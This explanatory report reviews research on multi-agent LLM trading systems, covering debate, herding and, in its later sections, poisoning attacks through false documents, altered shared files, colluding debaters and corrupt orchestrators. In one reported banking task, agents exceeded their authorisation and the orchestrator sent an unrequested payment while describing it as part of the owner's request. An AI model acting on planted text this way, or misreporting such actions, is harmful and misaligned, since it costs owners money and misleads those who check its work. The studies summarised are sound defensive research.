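Running an agent also costs money, whether or not it trades. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts model reasoning, tool use and repeated decisions among these costs. If a decision in a system like TradingAgents costs 50 cents and the agent reviews 20 stocks on each of 252 trading days, the bill comes to $2,520 a year. That is about 2.5 percent of the $100,000 account that might buy Harrow, but only about 0.025 percent of a $10 million fund. More rounds of debate would raise the bill, so the owner of a small account needs a larger improvement in returns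 to justify them.

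## What debate between agents changes in investment decisions

To isolate debate's effect on a trading system, researchers must change only how the agents communicate and keep the data, assets and trading rules the same. In the few experiments that come close to this, the effects were clearer on risk and on how similar the agents' portfolios became than on returns.

### Debating a portfolio

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Stanford University in which agents built stock portfolios for 35 past scenarios. Each scenario covers one quarter between late 2021 and 2025 and offers 3 to 35 stocks. The researchers deliberately included many scenarios from 2022, when markets fell. The agents read a memo with economic data, prices, summaries of company filings and news sentiment, and then went through four steps.

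1. Propose. Each agent has a speciality, such as company value, risk or price patterns, and proposes how much money to put into each stock.
2. Critique. The agents criticise each other's proposals.
3. Revise. Each agent answers the criticism and adjusts its portfolio.
4. Decide. A judge model writes the final portfolio, or software averages the revised ones.

The simulated account then held the portfolio for the quarter and paid no trading costs. Most agents ran on GPT-5 mini. The table gives averages over the 35 scenarios, in percent except for the Sharpe ratio. For the results in the last row, a model also checked whether each revision followed from the agent's reasoning, and made the agent try again if it had merely given in or ignored the criticism.

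| Arrangement | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, short prompt | 4.29 | 1.00 | 9.84 | 8.3 |
| Average of three agents, short prompts | 4.16 | 0.99 | 9.60 | 8.1 |
| Average of three agents, longest prompts | 4.08 | 1.04 | 8.29 | 17.0 |
| Average of three agents, causal prompts | 4.63 | 1.07 | 9.33 | 7.5 |
| Debate, causal prompts | 4.47 | 1.01 | 8.88 | 12.6 |
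| Debate with checked revisions, causal prompts | 4.31 | 1.03 | 8.64 | 13.8 |

The causal prompts asked agents to explain what would cause a stock to rise or fall. With these prompts, the maximum drawdown was 8.88 percent with debate and 9.33 percent with an average of the three agents' proposals. Debate also slightly lowered the return and the Sharpe ratio, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

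Huang and colleagues attribute the lower risk partly to holding more cash, but arithmetic suggests that cash could explain all of it. Debate reduced the share of money in stocks from 92.5 to 87.4 percent. An owner could have had the same protection without a debate by keeping the original stocks and moving about 5 percent of the account into cash, which would have reduced the drawdown to about 8.8 percent.

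Some smaller tests appear to show larger effects. On three scenarios, three agents that debated with the longest prompts had a drawdown of 5.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for a single agent. On two scenarios, four agents that debated for five rounds lost 0.3 percent. They first proposed holding between 10 and 50 percent in cash, but by the fifth round they all wanted 55 to 61 percent. Two or three scenarios are too few to estimate returns, but the shift shows that agents may agree to hold more cash when they criticise the risks in each other's proposals.

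### Better arguments without better returns

Huang and colleagues also measured how well the agents argued. GPT-5 scored each agent from 0 to 1 on four questions: whether its conclusions followed logically, whether the evidence supported its claims, whether it considered other explanations, and whether it justified its claims about causes. The reasoning score is the average of the four. The researchers instructed GPT-5 in the scoring prompt to ignore whether the decision made money.

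More demanding prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84. The score for supporting claims with evidence rose most, from 0.51 to 0.85. The prompts asked for much of what the scorer rewarded, such as numbered claims with cited evidence, so part of the gain may come from agents presenting their arguments better.

Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the return, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The score accounted for about half a percent of the variation in the Sharpe ratio.

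This test is weaker than one with 210 independent runs, because it used the same 35 scenarios six times each and so contains only 35 different market outcomes. It is also weaker because the agents all argued about equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in their scores. Huang and colleagues' regression is compatible with a rise in this score from 0.72 to 0.84 changing the Sharpe ratio by anything from −0.6 to +1.8.

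The comparison between prompts is more informative because the reasoning changes more. Replacing the short prompts with the longest ones raised the Sharpe ratio of the three-agent average from 0.99 to 1.04, while the return fell from 4.16 to 4.08 percent. Neither difference was significant, so the better-argued portfolios did not earn noticeably more.

In a separate comparison of 455 runs, debate beat an equal split among the available stocks in only 33 percent of them and earned 1.3 percentage points less on average. This result depends heavily on which agents took part. In 210 of the runs, the debaters included one agent that studied the economy and one that studied price patterns, and their portfolios returned about 2 percent, against 4.47 percent for the equal split. The debate in the table, among specialists in value, risk and price patterns, also returned 4.47 percent, apparently on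 the same scenarios. Debate therefore does not always do worse than an equal split, but none of these results shows it doing better on average.

### Limiting how far agents revise

Most of the disagreement between the agents disappeared in the first revision. To prevent this, software measured how much their portfolios differed from one another before and after revising. It used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical portfolios and grows as the agents put money into different stocks. If less than 80 percent of the original difference remained, the agents had to revise again and could change at most 10 percent of their portfolios.

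In debates between two agents, this limit raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.50 to 0.64, a gain of 0.14 with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.27. The return rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, still well below that of the equal split. Gentler requests to keep an independent view had no measurable effect.

The gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues added a third agent, a risk specialist. The software stepped in during 97 percent of these debates, but the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the limit had worked by stopping the price-pattern agent from copying the economist. But both agents also took part in the three-way debates, so this does not explain why the gain disappeared.

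The original gain may have been luck. Huang and colleagues tested three interventions, one of which made agents repair weak causal claims and slightly lowered the Sharpe ratio. If none of the three had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about an 8 percent chance of at least one result this strong. Counting the other performance measures and the gentler prompts they tried makes that chance higher.

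Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 mini's first proposals reflected training data about these quarters. If so, keeping agents close to those proposals would improve backtest results without improving future decisions.

The gain, if real, mainly suggests that unrestricted revision did harm, because a strict limit on revisions keeps the final portfolio close to the agents' first proposals. It does not show that debate helped, since averaging those proposals without debate might have worked as well.

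### Combining opposing views and adding rounds

*Macro Economists in the Machine* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on funds linked to commodities such as gold and energy. One agent gave the most weight to inflation, and another to growth and jobs. Every week for 124 weeks, both received the same seven economic indicators, and the same software turned their views into portfolios. A debate agent reviewed and combined the two views.

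The debate agent's Sharpe ratio was 0.004 below that of the inflation-focused agent alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Wang and colleagues conclude that debate mainly offset the poorly calibrated views of the growth-focused agent. This helps an owner who cannot tell in advance which agent will be right, but a plain average of the two agents might offer the same protection. The test covers a single interest-rate cycle, so the growth-focused agent could do better in another period.

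*Recursive Multi-Agent Trading System* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports no benefit from extra rounds of debate. Its trading system, RMATS, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.953 when its agents could exchange views over several rounds and 0.955 when they had only one. This is weak evidence about debate between language models, because the agents are fixed formulas. They receive no new information between rounds, and 27 of the 39 monthly decisions ended after one round even when more were allowed. Yang and colleagues credit most of the system's resilience to a rule that moves money into safer assets when political risk is high.

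The best case for communication between agents comes from *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (Shi and Hollifield, 2025). In 450 simulations, groups of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini wrote formulas for choosing stocks and revised them monthly from January 2024 to September 2025. Some groups worked in isolation, some saw a ranking of their members, and some held cooperative or competitive discussions.

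On a mixed list of stocks, cooperative discussion improved performance by 24.6 percent relative to isolated agents. On technology stocks, competitive discussion improved it by 18.2 percent. On financial stocks, no arrangement improved it by more than 7.7 percent. Shi and Hollifield suggest that cooperation suits stable markets and competition suits volatile ones, but three lists of ten stocks are too few to establish such a rule.

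Each arrangement ran 30 times on each list, which guards against chance differences in what the agents wrote. But all 30 runs traded the same ten stocks over the same 21 months, so they cannot show whether the gains would recur in another market. Discussion quality did not correlate with returns, which supports the Stanford result with a different measure of quality.

### Two hundred agents with separate accounts

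In October 2026, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 of simulated money each and let them trade at live market prices for seven trading days. The agents ran on four families of models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each family had five groups of ten agents:

- an isolated group, whose members could not communicate;
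- a competitive message board that ranked its members;
- a collaborative message board with a team score;
- a collaborative board where agents could also wake each other for an extra decision;
- a group whose members could read each other's published notes.

The experiment shows what happens when agents that each trade for their own account can read each other's ideas. They did not debate in the sense used so far, because no aggregator combined their views and nobody asked them to agree.

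Fayaz and colleagues tested whether the agents' portfolios became alike by measuring the share of money that two accounts had in the same stocks, leaving out a fund that tracks the S&P 500. If one agent has 20 percent of its account in Harrow, another has 15 percent, and they share no other stock, their overlap is 15 percent. The table gives each group's average overlap over the seven days.

| Group | DeepSeek | Grok | Opus | Sol |
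|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 13.9 | 8.4 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| Competitive board | 30.5 | 19.9 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| Collaborative board | 31.3 | 35.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Board with wake-up requests | 33.6 | 43.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| Shared notes | 40.1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.3 |

All four DeepSeek groups that communicated had at least twice as much overlap as the isolated DeepSeek group. Grok's three boards also had far more overlap than its isolated group. Its shared-notes group had about the same overlap as the isolated one, perhaps because some members avoided stocks that others already held. Communication had no consistent effect on overlap in the Opus and Sol groups.

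#### Why isolated groups matter

Agents can buy the same stock without copying each other, because they read the same news and may run on the same model. This could easily look like herding, so the isolated group serves as a baseline for how often it happens without contact. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second.

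The allocations of Shi and Hollifield's isolated agents also became more similar. In technology stocks, their average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.87 over 21 months, about the same as the 0.86 among agents that competed and talked. All the agents had the same data and tools, and the system gave more money to whichever strategies had recently done well.

The 200-agent experiment has only one group for each combination of model and arrangement, which weakens its baseline. One persuasive early post can influence all ten members of a group, so their ten accounts aren't ten independent tests. Each model family's four communicating groups are also compared with the same isolated group, so if DeepSeek's isolated group happened to be unusually varied, all four comparisons would exaggerate the effect of communication. Repeating the experiment with several groups per combination would settle this.

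#### Copied words and later trades

The agents' staggered start times allowed a more precise test. Each morning, software started the agents in an order unrelated to their previous returns. An agent that started late could read an earlier agent's new post, but two agents that started within a minute of each other could not read each other's. Comparing the two kinds of pairs shows the effect of a new post.

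Fayaz and colleagues found that seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it (95 percent interval, 1.7 to 11.8). They detected no effect on the same morning's trades. The estimate was 2.4 points (95 percent interval, −4.1 to 9.3), so an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed.

It seems more likely that the agents influenced each other over several days. One Opus agent posted a rule for halving its holding of a semiconductor fund if the fund fell well behind other parts of the market in a day. Five other members of its group repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten members had adopted it before the next trading day. Only one agent in the other Opus groups used the rule.

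Agents that communicated also tended to sell together. Between 40 and 91 percent of their sales came within 30 minutes of another group member's sale of the same stock, compared with 14 to 53 percent in isolated groups. The simulated orders didn't move prices, so the experiment could not measure whether selling together would have deepened the losses.

Telling agents to compete sometimes kept information from spreading. In the first six days of October, none of the 40 posts on Opus's competitive board described the posting agent's holdings, compared with 43 of 63 on its collaborative board. One agent reasoned that it could lose its advantage by sharing its ideas.

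#### What the accounts earned

The 200 accounts together gained 0.62 percent, while the S&P 500 fund gained 1.86 percent. Only 35 accounts beat the fund. Uninvested cash explains part of the gap, but only 27 accounts did better than the fund after Fayaz and colleagues adjusted for how much money each account had invested.

Agents that held the same stocks gained and lost money together. All ten members of the Grok group that had a board with wake-up requests traded the chipmaker Micron. They lost a combined total of about $13,300 on it, and the group's accounts lost 1.7 percent on average. Grok's shared-notes group, whose members held more varied stocks, gained 2.3 percent, the most of any group. Seven days is far too short a period to tell whether variety or luck made the difference.

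### Agreement without any messages

Models from different companies can also recommend the same trades without communicating. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks from February to November 2026. When all three recommended either buying or selling a stock, they all recommended buying 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent of the time after the market had fallen.

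The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9 percent if their errors had been independent. The analysis leaves out cases where a model recommended holding a stock, so it probably overstates how often the models agreed. A unanimous decision to buy may simply reflect the models' shared optimism about large American companies.

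*Fin-Bias* (2026) used a similar baseline to test how closely models' investment ratings matched those of human analysts. When the prompt included the analyst's rating, many models had average herding scores above 90 percent. But proprietary models such as GPT-5 already averaged in the mid-80s to low 90s when researchers removed the rating from the report, so much of the agreement did not depend on seeing it.

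*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, contrasts this with Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Agents may therefore follow an expert's written opinion more readily than they copy other traders, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

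Debate can greatly strengthen a preference that agents already share. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended how to invest $10,000. Over seven rounds, they read each other's portfolios and revised their own. At low temperatures, where the model's word choices are least random, they quickly agreed on portfolios dominated by American stocks. Their portfolios stayed more varied at higher temperatures.

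Okawa explains this with a model from physics. Suppose agents choose between two options, and let *m* be their average choice, from −1 if all choose one to +1 if all choose the other. In a simplified version, the average in the next round is

*m*(next) = tanh((*Jm* + *h*) / *T*)

where *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is a preference the agents had from the start, and *T* is the randomness of their choices. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

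If a group starts evenly split, with *J* = 1 and a slight preference, *h* = 0.05, the outcome depends on *T*. When *T* is 0.5, the average choice rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 over five rounds, so nearly everyone ends up choosing the same option. When *T* is 2, it settles at about 0.05 and the group stays almost evenly split. The shift between these outcomes happens where *J*/*T* passes 1, and in a small group it is gradual rather than sudden.

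Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced concentration in American stocks and improved returns. But the returns cover only about five weeks, from December 7, 2025 to January 12, 2026, and all 50 repetitions used the same market prices. A high share of American stocks isn't necessarily a mistake, since American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets.

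The explanation is uncertain for this model. When Okawa estimated conformity from a different task, about gender stereotypes, the GPT models conformed less than most others, and their estimates were below zero. The agents' portfolios may have become similar partly because low temperatures made their first answers similar.

### Is disagreement or new information missing?

Huang and colleagues argue that debate is valuable when it preserves different views, not when it improves each agent's argument. They base this on a formula for averaged forecasts:

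squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. Suppose two agents forecast that Harrow stock will return 2 and 10 percent next quarter, and it returns 5 percent. Their squared errors are 9 and 25, or 17 on average. Their average forecast is 6 percent and their diversity is 16, so the squared error of the average forecast is 17 minus 16, or 1. If a debate leads both agents to forecast 9 percent, the average squared error of the individual forecasts falls from 17 to 16. But diversity falls to zero, so the squared error of the average forecast rises from 1 to 16.

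The formula supports their explanation for forecasts but not for portfolios, because a portfolio that averages several others earns the average of their returns, however much they differ. Diversity can make that return steadier but cannot raise it. In the two-agent debates, the limit on revisions seemed to raise returns and left the maximum drawdown about the same. If that gain was real, it was probably because the agents' first proposals contained better stocks than their revised ones.

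Huang and colleagues also consider another explanation, that stock prices already reflect public information such as the filings, news and past prices their agents read. This would explain why better arguments did not bring better returns, and it fits the earlier finding that headlines added no clear benefit. It fits less well with the gains that Shi and Hollifield found from communication, unless those gains came from taking more risk or from luck in the period tested.

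Both explanations could be partly right, since agents may lose useful disagreement when they debate and may also have little new information to discuss. Researchers could separate the two by giving each agent information that other investors lack, then comparing a debate with an average of the agents' independent decisions. If the main obstacle is that prices already reflect what the agents know, agents with this new information should earn more even without debating. If the problem is lost disagreement, the average should beat an unrestricted debate.

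## False documents and compromised agents

In most of the experiments so far, the evidence could be incomplete, outdated or misread, but nobody was trying to deceive the agents. Premise 6 is that retrieval and debate still help when someone is trying to deceive them. In March 2026, the team behind a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and placed false reviews of it on the web. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

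Groups of agents can limit the damage from false documents, especially if some agents have good evidence and the component that makes the final decision weighs it. They protect much less against unauthorised actions, and not at all once an outsider controls the final decision.

### Three places where false material can enter

The documents are the easiest part of the system for an attacker to reach. Anyone who can publish online might get a forged takeover bid for Harrow Pumps into the trading agent's news search.

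A debater can also be corrupt from the start, because someone has tampered with its instructions or because it comes from an outside supplier. It then argues for an answer chosen in advance in every round, regardless of what is in the documents. Corrupting a debater or the orchestrator requires some access to the system. A corrupt orchestrator can ignore the debate, since it assigns the work and makes the final decision.

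### Does debate weaken an attack?

Liu and colleagues tested all three places in MADBench, which has 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases. In the standard set-up, five agents answer, read each other's reports and revise once. An orchestrator then decides, and only the orchestrator may change files or send payments. To compare a debate with a single agent under the same attack, they calculate an amplification factor:

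amplification factor = effect of the attack on the debate / effect of the attack on a single agent

Debate weakens the attack if the factor is below 1 and strengthens it if the factor is above 1. For false documents, the effect is the share of questions that a system answers correctly without the attack but wrongly with it. This share was 60.4 percent in debates and about 82 percent with a single agent, so the factor is 60.4/82, or about 0.74. Debate reduced the damage by about a quarter, but the attack still turned most of the right answers wrong.

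The comparison also favours debate because only three of the five debaters searched a store containing the false documents. When asked which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, the three affected agents answered John Clarke, and the other two correctly answered John Clauser. None of them changed their answer during the debate, so a majority vote would have chosen Clarke. The single agent also answered Clarke. The orchestrator chose Clauser because it found no reliable source behind the reports naming Clarke. The correct answer therefore depended on the unaffected stores and the orchestrator's judgement, and the exchange of arguments did not contribute to it.

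### Safer answers, riskier actions

Debate often increased unauthorised actions, in which the system read or changed something the task did not permit. The table gives the percentage of tasks with such actions. The single-agent figures are calculated from the published factors.

| Location of the false text | Aim of the attack | Single agent | Debate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Wrong answer | 0 | 36 | undefined |
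| Document store | Unauthorised read | 95 | 100 | 1.05 |
| Document store | Unauthorised change | 59 | 83 | 1.41 |
| Shared files | Wrong answer | 21 | 38 | 1.75 |
| Shared files | Unauthorised read | 50 | 96 | 1.93 |
| Shared files | Unauthorised change | 64 | 79 | 1.22 |

Some of these actions were harmless. In two of the runs Liu and colleagues describe, the orchestrator saved its analysis or answer in a new file when the task asked only for an answer. The measure also counts unauthorised actions that the agents would have taken in a debate without an attack.

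Using several agents can make wrong answers less likely but unauthorised actions more likely. Suppose false text misleads each of five agents with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others. A majority gives the wrong answer only if the text misleads at least three agents, which has a probability of 5.8 percent. But an unauthorised read takes only one misled agent, and the probability that the text misleads at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

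Only the orchestrator can change files or make payments. In one banking task, the owner wanted the system only to update an address. Altered text in a shared file led the agents to open an unrelated bill that contained a payment instruction. A single agent working alone also read the bill but changed only the address. In the debate, two of the five agents initially recommended paying the bill. After one round, all five did, including one that had said the task was only to update the address. The orchestrator then sent the payment of 98.70 and described it as part of the owner's request.

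The debaters had the same two files as the single agent, so they did not lack information. Better evidence can help answer a factual question, but whether a payment is authorised depends on what the owner asked for. A closer reading of the bill can't settle that, and neither can five agents agreeing to pay it.

### When debaters or the orchestrator are corrupt

Liu and colleagues also had three of the five debaters collude on the same false answer. A majority vote would have chosen that answer every time. When an orchestrator weighed the reports instead, the group got wrong 15 of the 53 questions (28.30 percent) that it had answered correctly without the attack. The figure was 11.32 percent when the three corrupt agents chose their false answers separately. Holding two or three rounds of debate instead of one did little to change the damage from collusion.

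At most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. But the orchestrator could still choose a wrong answer when honest agents only became unsure. Asked for the highest-grossing film, two honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*, while the colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, the honest agents reported that the evidence was unclear, and the orchestrator chose *Avengers: Endgame* because it was the majority answer.

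The group barely resisted when the corrupt agents pushed for an action instead of an answer. Unauthorised reads then occurred on every task, and unauthorised changes on 96 percent of tasks. A corrupt orchestrator made every answer wrong.

These results mostly come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the collusion test with newer models, the share of right answers that turned wrong fell to 6.90 percent with GPT-5 and 3.28 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised actions fell from 49 percent of tasks to 12 and 7 percent, respectively. They report results for newer models only for collusion aimed at answers, so it is unclear how well current models would handle the false documents or the payment.

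### A malicious member in a mixed group

Using different models seems a natural defence, because an argument that misleads one may not mislead another. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this in three-agent debates. They started with three copies of one model and replaced one copy with a different model, which either answered honestly or argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the original model's agents after the last round.

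| Original model and questions | Three copies | Honest newcomer | Malicious newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Nilayam and colleagues focus on the first exchange and measure what share of changed answers ended up wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was 89 percent with three copies, 35 percent with an honest newcomer and 90 percent with a malicious one. The malicious newcomer halved the number of right final answers. The measure does not reflect this harm because it leaves out how often answers changed, and the three copies rarely changed theirs.

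The choice of measure matters for a builder who cannot be sure that a newcomer is honest. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability:

break-even probability = gain from an honest newcomer / (gain from an honest newcomer + loss from a malicious one)

By their measure, adding a different model to the Llama 3.1 70B group helps on average unless the chance that it is malicious exceeds 98 percent. Measured by final accuracy, a benign model adds 29.3 points and a malicious one subtracts 20.0, so the threshold falls to 59 percent. For the small Llama model, it is only 34 percent. Even these thresholds are too high if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it could when the answer triggers a trade.

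An honest agent running on a different model also helped groups that already had a malicious member. Nilayam and colleagues looked at questions that all the honest agents first answered correctly, and counted how often at least one of them ended up wrong. With two honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B and a malicious one, this happened on 31 percent of such questions. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest copies, it happened on 6 percent. Part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b's own ability to keep a right answer, since it counted as one of the honest agents.

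The malicious agents worked alone and gave wrong answers to mathematics problems, which the others could check. Honest agents have much less to check a trading decision against.

### False posts and news in trading systems

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed several trading systems false social media posts about Apple, all of them negative. In the basic group, three analysts read social media, news and company fundamentals, and a coordinator combined their reports. Another system was a single agent that received all three kinds of information. Other groups had two or three coordinators, and another agent combined their views.

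The table shows how the attack changed each system's one-month return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Each column shows the results for a different share of false posts among those read.

| System | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.4 |
| Analysts and one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Analysts and two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
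| Bull and bear coordinators | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Three overlapping coordinators | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| TradingAgents | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.7 |

Sua and colleagues report that the basic group did sharply worse once 30 to 45 percent of the posts were false. Most of the loss had already occurred at 30 percent, so the sharp decline may begin at a somewhat lower share. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did no clear harm.

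Every group lost less than the single agent. The social media analyst became much more pessimistic, but the coordinators, who also received input from the other analysts, shifted less. The best results came from designs that separated the case for buying from the case against, or compared overlapping views. TradingAgents, which also has bull and bear researchers, lost less than the basic group except at the lowest share of false posts. Its returns became less volatile under attack, which suggests it traded more cautiously.

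The test covered one stock from November 1 to December 1, 2021, and used the small model GPT-4o-mini. Constant pessimism could help a system when the stock is falling. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the designs with several coordinators again lost much less than the single agent. But the basic group lost more than the single agent when at least 60 percent of the posts were false.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, reached a less favourable conclusion about debate. They gave false news on eight stocks to four designs based on GPT-4o-mini and measured how often it changed the decision to buy, sell or hold. The false news changed 75 percent of a single agent's decisions and 74 percent of those made after three analysts had debated. It changed 28 percent of the decisions made by a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader, and only 9 percent when an aggregator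 combined analysts' separate reports before a trader acted.

Stronger models were still vulnerable to false news. A separate test of single agents used five of the most effective false news items, which changed 65 percent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44 percent of GPT-4o's and 45 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-6 Astra's good result in MADBench may therefore not carry over to breaking news, where an agent often has no other source to check.

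Wang and Saxena did not test whether the aggregator design still reacts to true reports of sudden bad news, which can look just like false ones. A system that ignores all surprising news would therefore do well in their test, even though it would do badly in a real crisis.

### Why the studies disagree about groups

Part of the difference comes from how many agents read the false material. In the tests by Sua and colleagues, only one of three analysts read it, and in MADBench's document tests, three of five debaters did, so the others could supply a different view. In Wang and Saxena's trading debates, all three analysts read the same false news, so their agreement added no independent evidence. The payment in MADBench also began with a file that every agent could read.

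This can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts in the aggregator design read the same false news as the debaters. Wang and Saxena suggest that the trader in that design received a cautious summary, whereas after a debate it saw three analysts agreeing. In both their study and MADBench, false news or documents did less damage when a separate component weighed the reports before any agent acted, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of this step.

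Attacks on that component also do the most damage. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a system modelled on TradingAgents, using GPT-4.1 and market data from the first quarter of 2026. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each attack changed to the attacker's choice, counting only decisions that would otherwise have differed from it.

| Place of the attack | Attacker wants to sell | Attacker wants to buy |
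|---|---|---|
| News articles, 10% false | 21.8 | 19.1 |
| Social media posts, 10% altered | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| Bull or bear researcher | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Trader | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Risk manager with the final say | 95.5 | 98.9 |

The attacks used different methods and needed different access, so the table doesn't rank the roles by weakness. Still, the last row agrees with MADBench's result for a corrupt orchestrator. If the agent that checks the risk also makes the final decision, no later step can catch its errors.

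Na and colleagues also found that voting protects decisions only when the corrupt agents are too few to form a majority and the honest agents mostly agree. The attack on the risk manager changed nearly every decision, but the median effect of a single changed decision on the portfolio's final value was zero.

The studies also differ on how easily one corrupt debater can influence the others. Honest agents in MADBench almost never adopted a wrong answer, whereas a corrupt researcher in this trading system changed about half of the decisions. One likely reason is that agents can use documents to check who won a Nobel Prize but not whether a stock will rise. The researcher was also one of only two debaters, and the system had to act on their exchange.

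### Contradictions that agents can see

A false claim is easier to catch if the agents also see the true one. Many systems accidentally prevent this comparison because their shared memory resolves contradictions before any agent reads it, for example by keeping only the newer entry. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) planted 122 false entries in a memory used by three debaters and a judge. Of these attacks, 22 succeeded when the memory passed on only the entry it ranked highest, compared with 7 when it passed on both sides with their sources. Passing on both sides also raised the score for words shared with the correct answers from 0.12 to 0.46 out of 1.

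The benefit depends on retrieving the contradictions. In an earlier test that limited the search to fewer entries, most of them never reached the debaters, and successful attacks fell only from 5 to 3 out of 51. Khan and colleagues also did not test a single agent that saw both sides, so debate may not have been necessary.

A filter that scored new entries for trustworthiness rejected only 3 of the 122 false ones, because the false entries fitted what the memory already contained at least as well as many true entries did. The filter also lowered accuracy by marking true entries as outdated.

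Several sources can mislead an agent if they only appear to be independent. Bi and colleagues tested ten search agents on product recommendations and presented the same false claim in increasingly credible forms, without adding more false pages. The agents were worse at recognising the false evidence when ratings, certificates or reports seemed to support it. They made fewer false recommendations when they searched in several steps than when they read a fixed set of results, but they were no better at recognising false evidence. Prompts that urged caution made them check more often, yet they rarely withdrew a claim they had already accepted.

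Published trading designs do little to check where their news comes from. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 of them and found none that both records the origin of a report and compares it with other sources before acting. They also showed one false headline to three models from 2026, and each sold its entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that traded the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run.

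## Limits, thresholds and human approval between a decision and its execution

The agent's decision to buy Harrow takes effect only when ordinary code turns the model's reply into an order and sends it to a broker. A developer can add checks to this code, which runs after retrieval and debate. The code can reject an order that breaks a fixed limit, hold one back because the agent's confidence is low or several agents disagree, or wait for a person to approve the order.

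These checks catch different mistakes. In the MADBench banking task, all five agents came to favour an unauthorised payment, so a check for disagreement would have let it through. Code that pays only recipients on the owner's list would have stopped it. A limit on the size of a position would not reveal that the agent had misread Harrow's filing, though it would reduce the resulting loss.

### When acting alone is worthwhile

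Suppose a right decision about Harrow earns *G* = $300, a wrong one loses *L* = $400, and a person's review costs *c* = $40. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting alone earns on average

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Assume for now that the reviewer approves every right decision and blocks every wrong one. Asking first then earns *pG* − *c*. Acting alone is better when the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of the review, (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which means

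*p* > 1 − *c*/*L* = 1 − 40/400 = 90 percent

| Chance that the agent is right | Average result, acting alone | Average result, asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20 | $140 |
| 80% | $160 | $200 |
| 90% | $230 | $230 |
| 95% | $265 | $245 |

This threshold depends on the possible loss but not on the possible gain, which the agent collects with or without a review. If the position were ten times as large and a review still cost $40, the agent would need to be 99 percent sure to act alone. If no reviewer is available, the agent must choose between trading and staying in cash, and trading is worthwhile when its confidence is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 57 percent.

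Overconfidence makes the agent act when it should ask. Suppose it reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time. It would act alone because it expects to earn $265, but it would earn only $20 on average. Asking first would have earned $140, so the overconfidence costs $120 per decision. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be wider in practice. On GSM-Hard, the Ministral agents tested by Bertalanič and Fortuna reported 98.1 percent confidence on average after debate, but only 14.4 percent of their answers were right, partly because a length limit had cut many of them short.

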